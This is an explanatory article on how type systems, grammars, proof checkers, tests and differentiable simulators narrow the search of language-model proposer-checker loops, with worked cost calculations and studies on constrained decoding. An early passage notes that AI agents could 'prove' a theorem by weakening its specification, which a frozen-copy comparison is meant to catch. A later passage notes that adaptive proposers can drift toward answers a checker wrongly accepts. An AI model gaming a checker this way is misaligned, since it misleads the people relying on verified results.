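# How typed languages, proof assistants, property tests and differentiable simulators narrow the search of self-improving AI systems

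## What a search space is and what it costs to narrow one

A search space is the set of candidates that a system could propose as the answer to a problem, such as all the proofs someone might write for a theorem, all the programs that might sort a list, or all the designs for a computer chip. For most interesting problems, the space is far too large to check every candidate, and nearly all of them are wrong. Computer scientists have spent decades building tools that narrow the search, including typed programming languages, proof assistants, automatic tests and simulators. AI developers now use these tools to steer large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) as the models search for proofs, programs and, in some cases, better versions of themselves.

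### The loop

Nearly all such systems run the same loop. A proposer, today usually a language model, generates a candidate. A program called the checker accepts or rejects the candidate by comparing it with a specification, which states precisely what a candidate must satisfy. The system keeps accepted candidates and either discards rejected ones or returns them to the proposer with an error message. After a rejection, the proposer tries again.

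In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), researchers wrote specifications for quantum programs and set teams of AI agents to work on them. The agents received general instructions to optimize but no ideas specific to the problem. Each researcher could organize a team freely, from a single agent polishing one candidate to a hierarchy with separate teams for separate subroutines. Only the specification, the checker and the workflow stayed fixed. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, so an agent could in principle "prove" its theorem by weakening it. To catch this, a separate program compared every submission with a frozen copy of the specification.

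The loop is worthwhile where candidates are hard to produce but easy to check, which *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) calls the generator-verifier gap. According to *Pramana* (2026), correctness in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs against a score, depends on the evaluator, not the generator. The loop gives wrong results if the evaluator is bad, whereas a bad generator wastes money.

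### The tools

Some of the tools restrict the language the proposer writes in. A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small programming language that can express only what one kind of task needs. Regular expressions, for instance, can describe patterns in text but can't delete files. A type is a label on an expression that specifies which operations can be applied to it. A compiler checks types without running the program, and rejects code that tries to divide the word "cat" by two.

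Compilers also translate programs into intermediate forms on the way to machine code. In a typed intermediate representation (typed IR), every value has a type, such as the shape and number format of a tensor (an array of numbers). A compiler can then reject a program that multiplies a 128×64 matrix by a 32×16 one without running it.

Constrained decoding applies rules like these while a language model is generating text. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes how the decoder sets the probability of each token that violates the constraint to zero. If a date field reads "2026-1" so far, the decoder allows only 0, 1 or 2 as the next digit.

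A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software in which people or machines write mathematical statements and proofs as code. Its proof kernel, a small core program, makes the final check on every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, and the kernel confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) follows from the rules of arithmetic. The word "verifier" is more useful when reserved for checkers that give a guarantee this strong, though much of the literature uses it for any checker. Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematical text into such code by an AI system.

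Even when nobody has proved a program correct, it can be tested by running it. Property-based testing checks a general claim about a program on many automatically generated inputs. For example, a test might give a sorting function a thousand random lists and check that each comes back in order with the same elements. A scoring program runs a candidate program and returns a number, such as the milliseconds it took to sort a million items, and the system searches for candidates that improve that number.

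A differentiable simulator computes a result and how that result changes with each input. For example, if a simulated throw lands two metres short and the simulator computes that each extra degree of launch angle adds half a metre, the next throw should be about four degrees higher.

Developers can also leave the search space mostly unrestricted. They give a strong general model a harness, meaning the tools, context and control loop around it, and let it work in ordinary code or prose. For example, they might give a coding agent a terminal, a compiler and the instruction "make this faster".

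### What a good candidate costs

If a candidate takes d steps to write and each step offers b choices, there are bᵈ possible candidates. Ten choices at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ candidates. A machine that checked a billion per second would need about 3,000 years, and adding one more step would raise that to about 30,000 years.

Nobody searches like that, so the practical question is what one good candidate costs. Let g be the cost of generating a candidate, v the cost of checking it, and p the share of candidates that are good. Out of N proposals pN are good on average, and all N cost g + v. With a checker that makes no mistakes, the cost per accepted candidate is therefore

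N(g + v) / (pN) = (g + v) / p.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to compare language models. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. If p is zero, the cost is infinite.

Suppose one candidate in a thousand is good, and each candidate costs $0.02 to generate and $0.08 to check. Before the check, a developer can run a filter that costs $0.001 per candidate and rejects 90% of them. Or the developer can switch to a language in which the proposer never produces that 90%.

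| Arrangement | Cost per candidate written | Good ones per 1,000 written | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | $0.02 + $0.08 = $0.10 | 1 | $100 |
| Filter that loses no good candidate | $0.02 + $0.001 + 0.1 × $0.08 = $0.029 | 1 | $29 |
| Filter that loses a fifth of the good ones | $0.029 | 0.8 | about $36 |
| Language without the bad 90%, same generation cost | $0.10 | 10 | $10 |

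The filter can never bring the cost below $20, however cheap and accurate it is, because the proposer still has to write a thousand candidates at two cents each. The new language brings the cost below $20 because the proposer has to write only 100. Almost all of the $19 difference between the filter and the language is the cost of writing and filtering the other 900 candidates. This assumes that generation costs the same in the new language and that good candidates are ten times as common there, both of which a developer has to measure.

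In this example, losing a fifth of the good candidates costs about $7, while the filter saves $71. This calculation assumes that good candidates are interchangeable. If a problem has only one solution and the filter always rejects it, p is zero and the search will fail however much is spent.

Measured values of p are small in research mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave AI systems a budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems of the kind posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and formally checked every solution. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or about 3%, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per solution. The four other models solved none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) recounts an earlier screening of 700 conjectures listed as open, in which 13 counted as addressed. Eight of those already had solutions in the literature, which leaves five seemingly new solutions,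 or 0.7% of the 700.

These percentages are averages over very different problems, so they don't give the chance of success on the next one. An attempt succeeds one time in three on some problems and perhaps never on others. *h1* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving system of the same name, reports cost conditional on success. On Erdős problem 125, all 16 runs ended in timeouts of the Lean software, so the conditional cost is undefined even though the runs cost money.

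### Why the number of bad candidates is the wrong thing to count

The count bᵈ is a poor measure of how hard a search is for a language model. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, which makes b very large, but models routinely write working programs because they assign almost no probability to most of the space.

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, studied tree searches guided by a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next step. Their algorithm always extends the partial candidate with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. They proved that it reaches a solution after at most d/π extensions, where d is the solution's depth and π is the probability the policy gives to the whole path to it.

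The number of choices, b, does not appear in that bound. If a policy splits its probability evenly between two options at each step, π = 1/2ᵈ and the search again grows exponentially, reaching about two million extensions at depth 20. If the policy instead puts 90% on the right option at each of the 20 steps, π is about 0.12 and the search needs fewer than 200 extensions, whether the remaining 10% covers one wrong option or a thousand. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) extends the bound to language models. The guarantee is weaker there because a model samples only a few continuations at each point, and the bound covers only solutions that can be reached through those samples.

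A restriction is useful to the extent that it takes probability away from bad candidates. Banning a trillion strings the model would never write does nothing, while stopping one habitual mistake may help a great deal. A grammar check removes nearly the whole space by count, because almost every string of characters breaks the grammar of a programming language. But *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) found that only 6% of the compilation errors in model-written code were syntax errors. The models had already learned the grammar, and most of the remaining errors were type errors.

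### Impossible, rejected early, or explained

A tool can make a bad candidate impossible to write, reject it before the system has done much work on it, or tell the proposer what to change. The running example in *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) shows these three effects separately, though people often call them all "constraints".

Suppose a model has to write a Rust function that strips a header from a message. Line two makes `tag` a reference to the header inside the message, line three deletes the header, and line four uses `tag`. Rust's memory rules forbid this because a program may not change a value while a reference to it is still in use.

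An ordinary compiler reports the error only after the model has finished all eight lines, and by then later lines may build on the mistake. Constrained decoding prevents the error by blocking the dot in `tag.` on line four, the point at which the error becomes unavoidable. But the fix belongs on line two, which the model can no longer revise, and the model isn't told why the dot was blocked. It has to continue with an unnatural name that begins with "tag". Generative compilation completes the half-written function with placeholders, passes it to the ordinary compiler and returns the error message four and a half lines sooner. The model then goes back and makes `tag` a copy. In tests with seven models on two kinds of Rust task, generative compilation led to fewer compilation errors and more working code than feedback on the finished program in most combinations of model and task.

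In the cost formula, making some candidates impossible to generate changes p. Rejecting a candidate early saves v and whatever part of g the system has not yet used. Feedback raises p for the next attempt, so attempts are no longer independent and a single p no longer describes the loop. The same type rules can serve any of these purposes, depending on where in the loop a developer puts them. A gradient from a differentiable simulator is the most detailed form of feedback because it gives a direction for every input at once.

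A proposer that adapts to a checker's feedback can also drift towards candidates the checker wrongly accepts. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) formally analyses how a checker that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances when a search uses it repeatedly.

### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker is sound if it never accepts a candidate that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects a candidate that satisfies it. Soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful, because a program that rejects everything is sound. Property tests are unsound, since a thousand random lists may miss the one that breaks the sorting function. Lean's proof kernel is sound for practical purposes, but only relative to the specification someone gave it.

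Checkers in use sometimes reject valid solutions and sometimes accept wrong ones. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in the cleaned-up version came from the rest, and a year later 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong answers.

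Lost good candidates do the most damage where good ones are rare. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, point out that accuracy is a useless measure there: with one valid solution in a thousand, a filter that rejects everything is 99.9% accurate. They count instead how many candidates a human expert must read for each valid solution that gets through,

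1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)),

where TNR is the share of invalid candidates that the filter rejects and FNR the share of valid ones that it loses. With p at one in a thousand and a filter that stops 90% of the invalid ones, the expert reads about 101 candidates per valid solution. If the filter also loses a fifth of the valid ones, it is about 126. Their own method has a model hunt for possible errors and then asks separately whether each alleged error is real and fatal. At the same low rate of lost solutions, it cut the invalid candidates that reached reviewers by 46% on average compared with a vote among model judgments.

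A constraint applied during generation can exclude good candidates and also make the model's remaining output worse. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested a type constraint that did not support some ordinary TypeScript features. Qwen-2.5-32B, the best of the six models tested, solved 82.3% of one benchmark's problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Whenever the constraint blocked a valid continuation, the model had to take an unlikely one, and it often kept generating text until the budget ran out. In a further experiment on syntax, constraints that rejected valid programs cut correctness by up to 97%. A constraint that accepted every valid program raised correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. These are small models by 2026 standards. The results suggest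 that stronger models gain less from a good constraint, but the experiment does not show how much a bad one would hurt them.

Accepting bad candidates is worse than rejecting good ones once the system keeps what it accepts. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) use a mathematical model to show that rejecting good candidates slows discovery, whereas accepting bad ones corrupts the store of results. If a checker accepts every good candidate and 1% of bad ones, and one candidate in a thousand is both new and good, the store gains about ten wrong results for each right one. As the easy discoveries run out and that share falls to one in ten thousand, the store gains about a hundred wrong results for each right one, so an error rate that was tolerable at the start becomes intolerable later.

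### What "self-improving" covers

A self-improving system is one whose accepted outputs change the system that makes the next proposals. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require that the loop run without continuous human supervision and that each round build on the one before. They allow outside checkers. The term covers three different activities.

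The most established way for a system to improve itself is to train on its own checked outputs. A model generates candidates, a checker filters them, and developers retrain the model on those that pass, as they did with AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proofs in Lean. Retraining improves p, the model's distribution over candidates. Avestimehr and colleagues identify the danger of lock-in. If retraining keeps rewarding early successes and nothing keeps the model close to its original, broader distribution, the probability of generating an undiscovered solution can shrink exponentially, and the system may never find it.

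A system can also rewrite its own tools or code while the underlying model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues did this with a harness that writes checkers for other agents' tasks. In each of 32 rounds, a model or the researchers proposed one edit, which was kept only if it made the harness's verdicts match the official ones more closely on tasks set aside for validation. Four of the 32 edits were kept. This gives a rough idea of how many proposed edits pass such a test, though it is only a partial case of self-improvement because people proposed some of them.

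The most ambitious meaning of self-improvement is the automation of AI research, where models choose the data, run the training and evaluate the result. Research ideas are hard to check because no program accepts or rejects them the way Lean accepts or rejects a proof. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, ranks checks in tiers, with sound formal verifiers at the top and the model's own judgment in the eighth tier. It argues that a field's results deserve trust in proportion to the strongest independent check possible in that field.

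### Five positions

People who build these systems disagree about which part of the loop deserves the effort. Some would restrict the language so that the proposer cannot write most bad candidates. Others would let it write anything and use a proof checker to accept or reject the result. A third group relies on property tests and scores from running programs. Those who work with differentiable simulators would follow a gradient from each candidate to a better one. Still others would rely on a stronger general model and build in as few constraints as possible, a position that *h1* applies to theorem proving and calls "the bitter lesson".

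## Restricting the language in which programs are written

Programming language researchers have long argued that the best way to deal with bad programs is to make them impossible to write. A type rule covers every input, not just the ones someone tested. Good rules are hard to design, but the designer does the work once and every later search benefits.

Rejecting a fragment also rules out every larger program that contains it. For example, `negate(xs)` is meaningless if `xs` is a list. A search that rejects this fragment never builds the larger programs, whereas a search that relies on tests has to build and run them one at a time.

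### Counting the programs that types remove

A tiny language might have one integer `x`, one list of integers `xs` and four functions. `length` turns a list into an integer, `reverse` and `sort` turn a list into a list, and `negate` turns an integer into an integer. A program in this language is a chain of nested calls, such as `negate(length(sort(xs)))`.

Without types, a chain of ten calls has two possible starting points and four choices at each step, which makes 2 × 4¹⁰ = 2,097,152 programs. Most contain nonsense like `reverse(negate(x))`.

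Let Lₙ be the number of well-typed programs with n calls that return a list, and Iₙ the number that return an integer. A list can only come from reversing or sorting another list, so Lₙ = 2Lₙ₋₁. An integer comes from negating an integer or taking the length of a list, so Iₙ = Iₙ₋₁ + Lₙ₋₁. Both counts start at 1, so both equal 2ⁿ. Ten calls therefore give 1,024 programs of each type, or 2,048 in total. If the task asks for an integer, only 1,024 of the original two million candidates remain. A typed search has as many candidates at 20 calls as the untyped search has at ten.

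Many of these 1,024 programs do the same thing. Reversing a list twice gives back the original, sorting makes any earlier reversal irrelevant, and neither operation changes the length. Of the 1,024 integer programs, 682 compute the length of `xs`, 341 compute its negative, and the last one negates `x` ten times and returns `x`. A search that starts with the shortest programs and keeps one for each distinct behaviour finds only eight behaviours at any depth: four lists (original, reversed, ascending and descending) and four integers (`x`, the length and their negatives). The search ends after building 18 programs.

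A search usually treats two programs as equivalent if they give the same outputs on a few example inputs, even though they may differ on others. If the only example is the list [1, 2, 3], a program that sorts the list and one that returns it unchanged give the same output, and the search may discard the one the user wanted.

### Program synthesis before language models

Restricted languages now exist for jobs from database queries to GPU code, but the best-known success is in spreadsheets. People asking for spreadsheet help often described the task by giving a few examples of inputs and desired outputs. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a small language for manipulating text, with restricted regular expressions, conditionals and loops, and an algorithm that finds programs in that language from such examples. Excel has included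 this feature, called FlashFill, since the 2013 version.

Suppose a column contains "Ada Lovelace" and the user types "Lovelace,A." beside it. *NESTER* (2022), a paper on causal inference that uses FlashFill as an illustration, gives a program for this kind of task. The program joins the text after the last space, a comma, the first character of the input and a full stop.

*NoFAQ* (2016) describes the graph that FlashFill builds to find such a program. The graph has a node for each position in the output, so the 11 characters of "Lovelace,A." give 12 nodes. An arrow between two nodes carries every expression that produces the text between them. For example, the arrow across "A" carries the constant "A" and "the first character of the input". Any path from the first node to the last, with one expression chosen from each arrow, is a program that gives the right output. The graph has only 66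 arrows but 1,024 paths, and it represents far more programs than that because most arrows carry several expressions.

When the user adds "Grace Hopper" and "Hopper,G." as a second example, FlashFill builds a second graph and keeps only the programs that appear in both graphs. This eliminates programs that output "A" as a constant. Because many programs fit any small set of examples, FlashFill then ranks the remaining programs and picks the most plausible one. Gulwani reports that the algorithm took a fraction of a second on various benchmark examples. Millions of people have benefited from FlashFill, according to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field.

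*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama et al., 2006) describes Sketch, a system in which programmers write most of a program and leave holes for the system to fill where the details are easy to get wrong. Suppose the task is to take a 32-bit number x and return a number with a single 1 at the position of x's rightmost 0. The programmer suspects that the answer has the form ~(x + □) & (x + □), where each □ is a 32-bit hole, ~ flips every bit, and & keeps the bits that are 1 on both sides. The two holes can be filled in 2⁶⁴ ways, or about 18 quintillion.

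A solver first looks for a filling that works on one input, such as x = 0, where the answer should be 1. It might pick 2 and 1. A checker then searches for an input on which that filling fails and finds x = 1, where the program returns 0 instead of 2. The solver now looks for a filling that works on both inputs. When it proposes 0 and 1, the checker finds no failure among the 4.3 billion possible inputs, so the search ends.

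This loop is called counterexample-guided synthesis. It works well when a few inputs on which candidate programs fail rule out nearly all the wrong fillings, so the solver never has to handle every input at once. Sketch produced the most complex part of an efficient implementation of AES, a standard encryption algorithm, in about an hour.

*Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types* (Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama, 2016) uses the type as the specification. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a logical condition attached, such as "a list of length n". The paper's system, Synquid, searches for a program with the requested type and discards an unfinished expression as soon as its type conflicts with the goal.

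Suppose the user asks for a function that takes a natural number n and an element of any type, and returns a list of length n. Synquid first tries the empty list, which has the right length only if n is 0, so it puts the empty list in an "if n is 0" branch. For the other branch, it tries putting the element in front of the list that the function returns for n − 1. A logic solver confirms that 1 + (n − 1) = n, which completes the program. The user doesn't need to give examples, because a function that must work for elements of any type can only fill the list with copies of the element it received. Synquid also found several sorting algorithms and operations on balanced search trees, which were more complex than the programs earlier synthesizers had produced.

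In all three systems, people chose the language. DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong, Nye and colleagues described in a 2021 paper of the same name, extends its own. It starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, and repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, guided by a neural network that predicts which operations will be useful.
2. It looks for pieces that recur in the solutions and adds the most useful ones to its library as new operations.
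3. It trains the network on the solved tasks and on made-up tasks, which it creates by running random programs from the library.

Adding an operation increases the number of choices at each step but can make programs shorter. If a program takes ten calls to write with four operations, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, candidates of that length. If a fifth operation shortens the program to five calls, there are 5⁵, or 3,125. On list problems, DreamCoder built operations for filtering a list, finding its maximum and finding its nth largest element. It could then sort a list with a short program that finds each nth largest element in turn. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for the same program using only the original operations would take more than 10⁷⁰ years.

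### Grammars as filters on a language model

All four systems find short programs in small languages. A language model can write hundreds of lines of ordinary code, but with no guarantee that the code is valid. Constrained decoding combines the two approaches by applying a language's rules while the model writes.

To enforce a grammar, the decoder runs a parser alongside the model. After `{"age":` in JSON, the parser can accept a digit, a quotation mark or an opening bracket, but not a comma, so the decoder blocks every token that starts with a comma.

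Tokens make this harder because they don't line up with the units of a grammar. A single token may contain the end of a string, a comma and the start of the next string. The decoder has to check, for each of tens of thousands of tokens, whether all its characters can follow the text so far. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) lists how current engines avoid repeating all this work at every step. Some compute in advance which tokens fit which parts of a grammar. XGrammar, a widely used engine, compiles the grammar into a form that makes the runtime check fast. Others update the parser's state incrementally with each token. These savings are largest when the grammar stays fixed.

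*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the resulting guarantee covers only what the decoder can emit, not whether the program has the intended meaning or whether the model finishes writing it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that masking also distorts the model's choice among valid programs, because it does not weight each token by the chance of successfully completing the program after it.

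*SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) reported that its grammar-based decoder eliminated all syntax errors in generated JSON and 96% of those in generated Python and Go code. Grammar-based decoding suits JSON because a single misplaced bracket can stop other software from reading the output. Some model providers now enforce a requested JSON format on their own servers.

Biagiola and colleagues tested which errors a complete grammar fails to prevent in TOML, a configuration file format. Without the grammar, Qwen-2.5-32B wrote 102 invalid files out of 1,000. In 66 of them, the error was a repeated key, which the grammar does not detect. With the grammar, 6.6% of the files were still invalid.

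An earlier system, *Synchromesh*, already restricted a model's output with rules on scope and types as well as syntax. In a database query, for instance, such rules can block a column name that doesn't exist. Before the model writes, Synchromesh also retrieves examples similar to the user's request and shows them to the model. Tests with GPT-3 and Codex, two early OpenAI models, covered database queries, charts and a language for calendar tasks. Retrieval and constraints each improved accuracy, and their benefits were complementary.

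All these decoders assume that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in masked positions in any order, so a half-written program may have gaps in the middle. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) adapts grammar constraints to these models. The model proposes a token for any open position, and the decoder looks ahead to check whether the text can still be completed. If it can't, the model tries another token.

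### Types as filters

A context-free grammar cannot express the type rules behind most compilation errors because it does not record which variables the program has declared or what they contain. The most detailed attempt to apply such rules during decoding is *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, which Niels Mündler, Jingxuan He and colleagues presented at the programming-languages conference PLDI in June 2025.

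Its central example is a function that decides whether a piece of text is a whole number. The model has written this much:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

A grammar rejects only the first of these five continuations, while the type rules reject the first four:

| Continuation | Grammar | Types | Reason |
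|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | reject | reject | The bracket after `parseInt` is still open |
| `ber` | accept | reject | There is no variable named `number` |
| `()` | accept | reject | `num` is a number, not a function |
| `, 10)` | accept | reject | `parseInt` needs a string as its first argument |
| `.toString()` | accept | accept | It turns the number into a string |

CodeLlama 34B, one of the models in the study, chose the fourth continuation when it wrote without constraints.

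Before accepting a token, the decoder must check whether the partial program can still be completed into a well-typed one. An ordinary compiler can't check this because it rejects every unfinished program. Mündler, He and colleagues instead built a prefix automaton, a machine that reads the program one character at a time. Each of its states records which piece of syntax is unfinished, which variables exist and what their types are. The automaton is built so that every state it can reach has at least one continuation to a complete, well-typed program. The decoder rejects a token if any of its characters leaves the automaton with no state to go to.

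In the example, the automaton records after the first line that `text` is a string, and after the second that `num` is a number. When it reads `parseInt(`, it moves to a state that requires a string. It then reads `num`, a number, so it must check whether a further operation could turn the number into a string.

The automaton searches a graph in which types are nodes and operations are arrows. The arrow `.toString` leads from "number" to "function that takes nothing and returns a string", and calling that function leads to "string". Because this path reaches the required type, the automaton allows a full stop after `num`. The decoder blocks a comma or a closing bracket there, since either would end the argument while it is still a number.

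The graph can be infinite, because some operations produce ever more complicated function types. The search therefore skips types that are much more complex than its starting and target types. As a result, it can miss a route and block a valid program, but it never accepts a dead end. In the terms of the previous section, the check is sound but incomplete.

The same rules can catch a mistake in a program's logic. DeepSeek Coder 33B, asked for the largest divisor of a number, wrote a correct loop but returned nothing if the loop ended without finding one. TypeScript requires a function declared to return a number to do so on every path, so the decoder didn't let the model close the function, and the model added `return 1`.

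### What type constraints gained

Mündler, He and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. On HumanEval, each model wrote four programs for each of 159 problems, or 636 in all. The table compares ordinary decoding with type-constrained decoding.

| Model | Programs that failed to compile | Share that passed the tests |
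|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 → 44 | 29.1% → 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 → 13 | 56.6% → 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 → 2 | 69.5% → 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 → 5 | 68.9% → 71.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 → 28 | 41.0% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 → 2 | 79.6% → 81.8% |

Compilation errors fell by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, whereas a perfect grammar constraint would have removed only 9% and 5%, respectively. The share of correct programs rose by only about two percentage points on either benchmark, mainly because few programs had failed to compile. On HumanEval, 292 of 3,816 programs (less than 8%) had failed to compile, so fixing all of them could have added less than eight points.

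The gain was larger when the models had to repair programs that didn't compile. Type constraints raised the average share of working repairs from 34% to 41% on HumanEval and from 29% to 37% on MBPP.

The remaining errors came mostly from programs that the model never finished writing. For instance, when the constraint stopped CodeLlama from using a method that doesn't exist, the model chained string operations until it ran out of time.

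Constrained decoding also increased the median time per problem, by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, with a prototype written in Python. The decoder checks only the token the model picks, and with Gemma 2 2B the first choice was valid 99.4% of the time. Grammar-based decoders usually check the whole vocabulary at every step. When Mündler, He and colleagues tried this, every problem exceeded the five-minute limit.

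These results depend on how the experiment handled unconstrained programs that already compiled. Mündler, He and colleagues kept those programs and regenerated only the others under the constraint, because their system covers only part of TypeScript. The constraint therefore could not have broken a program that already worked.

Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the same six models, which helps explain why they found a loss instead of a gain. Without constraints, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that the TypeScript compiler accepted, but the constraint's type checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%. The two studies suggest that a developer with an incomplete type constraint should apply it only after an unconstrained program fails to compile.

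### Successors for Rust and Lean

Later work has tried to make type constraints easier to build. The TypeScript system required about 11,000 lines of code to cover a fraction of one language. *ChopChop* (2025) presents a general framework that takes a rule written by the developer and determines whether any completion of a partial program satisfies it. The framework was tested on two rules, type safety and equivalence to a given program. *AGDecode* (2026) attaches rules about meaning to a grammar and applies them even mid-word, as the model spells out a name character by character.

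Rust is a more demanding target because its compiler also tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory. *TreeCoder* (2025) guides a search over partial programs with rust-analyzer, the tool that underlines errors in Rust code editors. On a Rust version of MBPP, the share of programs that compiled rose from 63.8% to 88.3%.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, the group behind the TypeScript work, also built a Rust checker for generative compilation, with the opposite priorities. The TypeScript checker never approves a dead end but sometimes blocks a valid program. The Rust checker is designed never to reject a partial program that can still become valid, but it may miss a dead end until the model has finished the statement. The group proved both properties in Lean for a small language modelled on Rust, and argued less formally that the first also holds for Rust itself. Because the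 checker can miss dead ends, it can't serve as a hard filter on tokens. Instead, it sends the model an error message, which also works with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities.

It also takes far less work to build. The part that fills the gaps in a half-written program with placeholders has about 5,000 lines of code, while the Rust compiler that does the checking has about 600,000.

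Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested models on two difficult tasks, translating C libraries into Rust and writing programs that use recently changed libraries. Without feedback, an average of 65.9% of the results failed to compile. This fell to 20.7% when the models received ordinary compiler messages after each complete attempt, and to 13.1% when they received messages while writing. Most of the improvement came from letting the models see compiler errors at all.

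For Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, the share of C translations that passed their tests rose from 32.0% to 61.0% with ordinary feedback and to 62.3% with early feedback. Ordinary feedback added an average of 233 seconds to each task, while combining it with early feedback added 135.

*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) restricts the form of the model's output without changing the decoder. To translate a theorem from English into Lean, the model fills in a record with separate fields for the objects and their types, the hypotheses and the conclusion. A template of about 30 lines turns the record into a Lean statement. Lean then type-checks the statement, and the model revises the record if there are errors, up to a fixed number of attempts.

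### Well typed and still wrong

A program can satisfy every type rule and still do the wrong thing. In the tiny language above, `length(xs)` and `negate(length(xs))` are both integers, so a search cannot use their types to choose between them.

The same happens with real models. For Gemma 2 27B, type constraints made 26 programs compile that had failed to before, but nine of them still failed their tests. For Qwen2.5 32B, six of 21 such programs still failed.

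A constraint can even cause such an error. Biagiola and colleagues describe a task that required a program to count palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. The model began to call a function named `isPalindrome`, which it would normally have defined further down. The constraint didn't support calling a function before its definition, so it blocked the name after the first two letters. The model instead wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks whether a value is "not a number", and the program compiled but gave the wrong answer.

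*Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) argues that filters have a general weakness. Blocking ill-typed programs doesn't teach the model anything about types and may make the mix of well-typed programs worse. The paper proposes training models to generate a program together with the reasoning that establishes its types, so that the model learns how the two are connected.

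Richer types also exclude more wrong programs. `reverse(xs)` and `sort(xs)` both return lists of integers, but only `sort(xs)` always satisfies the refinement type "a list in ascending order with the same elements as `xs`". Whoever writes that type has to get it exactly right, because without the words "with the same elements as `xs`", a program that always returns the empty list would also satisfy it.

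## Typed intermediate representations for compilers, GPU code and model design

Searching for code that runs AI models faster has an advantage over most program search because a slow program that already works can serve as the specification. A candidate is correct if it computes the same result, and the goal is to find the fastest correct candidate.

The way candidates are described affects how hard that search is. In raw GPU code, one design change can require consistent edits in many places, and most combinations of edits break the program. A bare formula such as "multiply A by B" avoids these errors but omits the choices a search could optimize. A typed IR records the choices that affect speed, and its types exclude many combinations that cannot work.

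### One matrix product

Suppose a model multiplies a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix A by a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix B. The result, C, contains about a million numbers, each the sum of 4,096 products. The compiler works out the shape of C from the types of A and B, which also record their number formats.

Number formats limit precision. In the common 16-bit format, FP16, numbers above 2,048 are at least two apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. If all 4,096 products equal 1, a running total in FP16 stops at 2,048, half the correct sum. A typed IR can give the total its own 32-bit type while A and B stay in 16 bits.

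The IR can also record where each piece of data is stored. A GPU has a large, slow device memory, a small, fast shared memory for each group of threads (a thread block), and even faster registers for each thread. A and B are about 8 MB each, while a thread block on Nvidia's H100 can use at most 227 KB of shared memory, so the program has to process them in pieces.

For example, 64 thread blocks can each compute a 128×128 tile of C. At each step, a block copies a 128×64 piece of A and a 64×128 piece of B into shared memory, 16 KB each, multiplies them and adds the result to its running total. After 64 steps the tile is finished. If the GPU read a row and a column from device memory separately for every number in C, it would read about 17 billion bytes. With tiles it reads 134 million, 128 times fewer. If the pieces are too large for shared memory, the compiler can reject the plan before it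 generates any code.

Changing the tile size affects speed but not C. Other rewrites change the formula itself, such as replacing (PQ)X with P(QX), which is equal for any matrices with matching shapes. If P is 4,096×16, Q is 16×4,096 and X is 4,096×8, computing PQ first takes about 403 million multiplications, while computing QX first takes about one million. The two results are equal in exact arithmetic but can differ slightly after rounding, so tests of GPU code usually allow a small tolerance.

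### Separating the computation from its schedule

*Halide* (Ragan-Kelley, Barnes and colleagues, 2013) presented a language for image processing in which the programmer writes the algorithm, which defines what each pixel equals, separately from the schedule, which determines the order of the work, what runs in parallel and where intermediate values are stored. An optimized image-processing program often runs about ten times faster than a naive version.

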